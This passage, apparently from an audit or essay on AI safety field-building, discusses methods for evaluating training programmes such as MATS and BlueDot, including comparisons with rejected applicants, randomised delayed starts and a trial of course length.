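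In the comments on the audit, a MATS staff member objected to admitting fellows at random, arguing that the loss from admitting weaker fellows would be too great when there may be only a few years left. This is a reasonable objection to a lottery, but it does not apply to comparing fellows with rejected applicants, because that does not change who gets in.

Another option is to randomly assign people to take the course straight away or later, then compare the two groups. The UK government's Evaluation Task Force did this for a course that trains civil servants to teach evaluation methods, and compared participants' confidence in teaching, according to its *Evaluation Academy Final Evaluation Report*. BlueDot starts courses often enough to copy the design. However, people who move into AI safety seem to take about a year on average, so a wait of two or three months would be long enough to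 measure only early steps such as job applications.

These designs test whether a course works, but not whether its length matters. The randomised trial of AGI Strategy's two versions, proposed earlier for completion rates, would test the effect of length if BlueDot also looked up both groups 18 months later. BlueDot should also ask the graduates' employers whether they had another equally good candidate.
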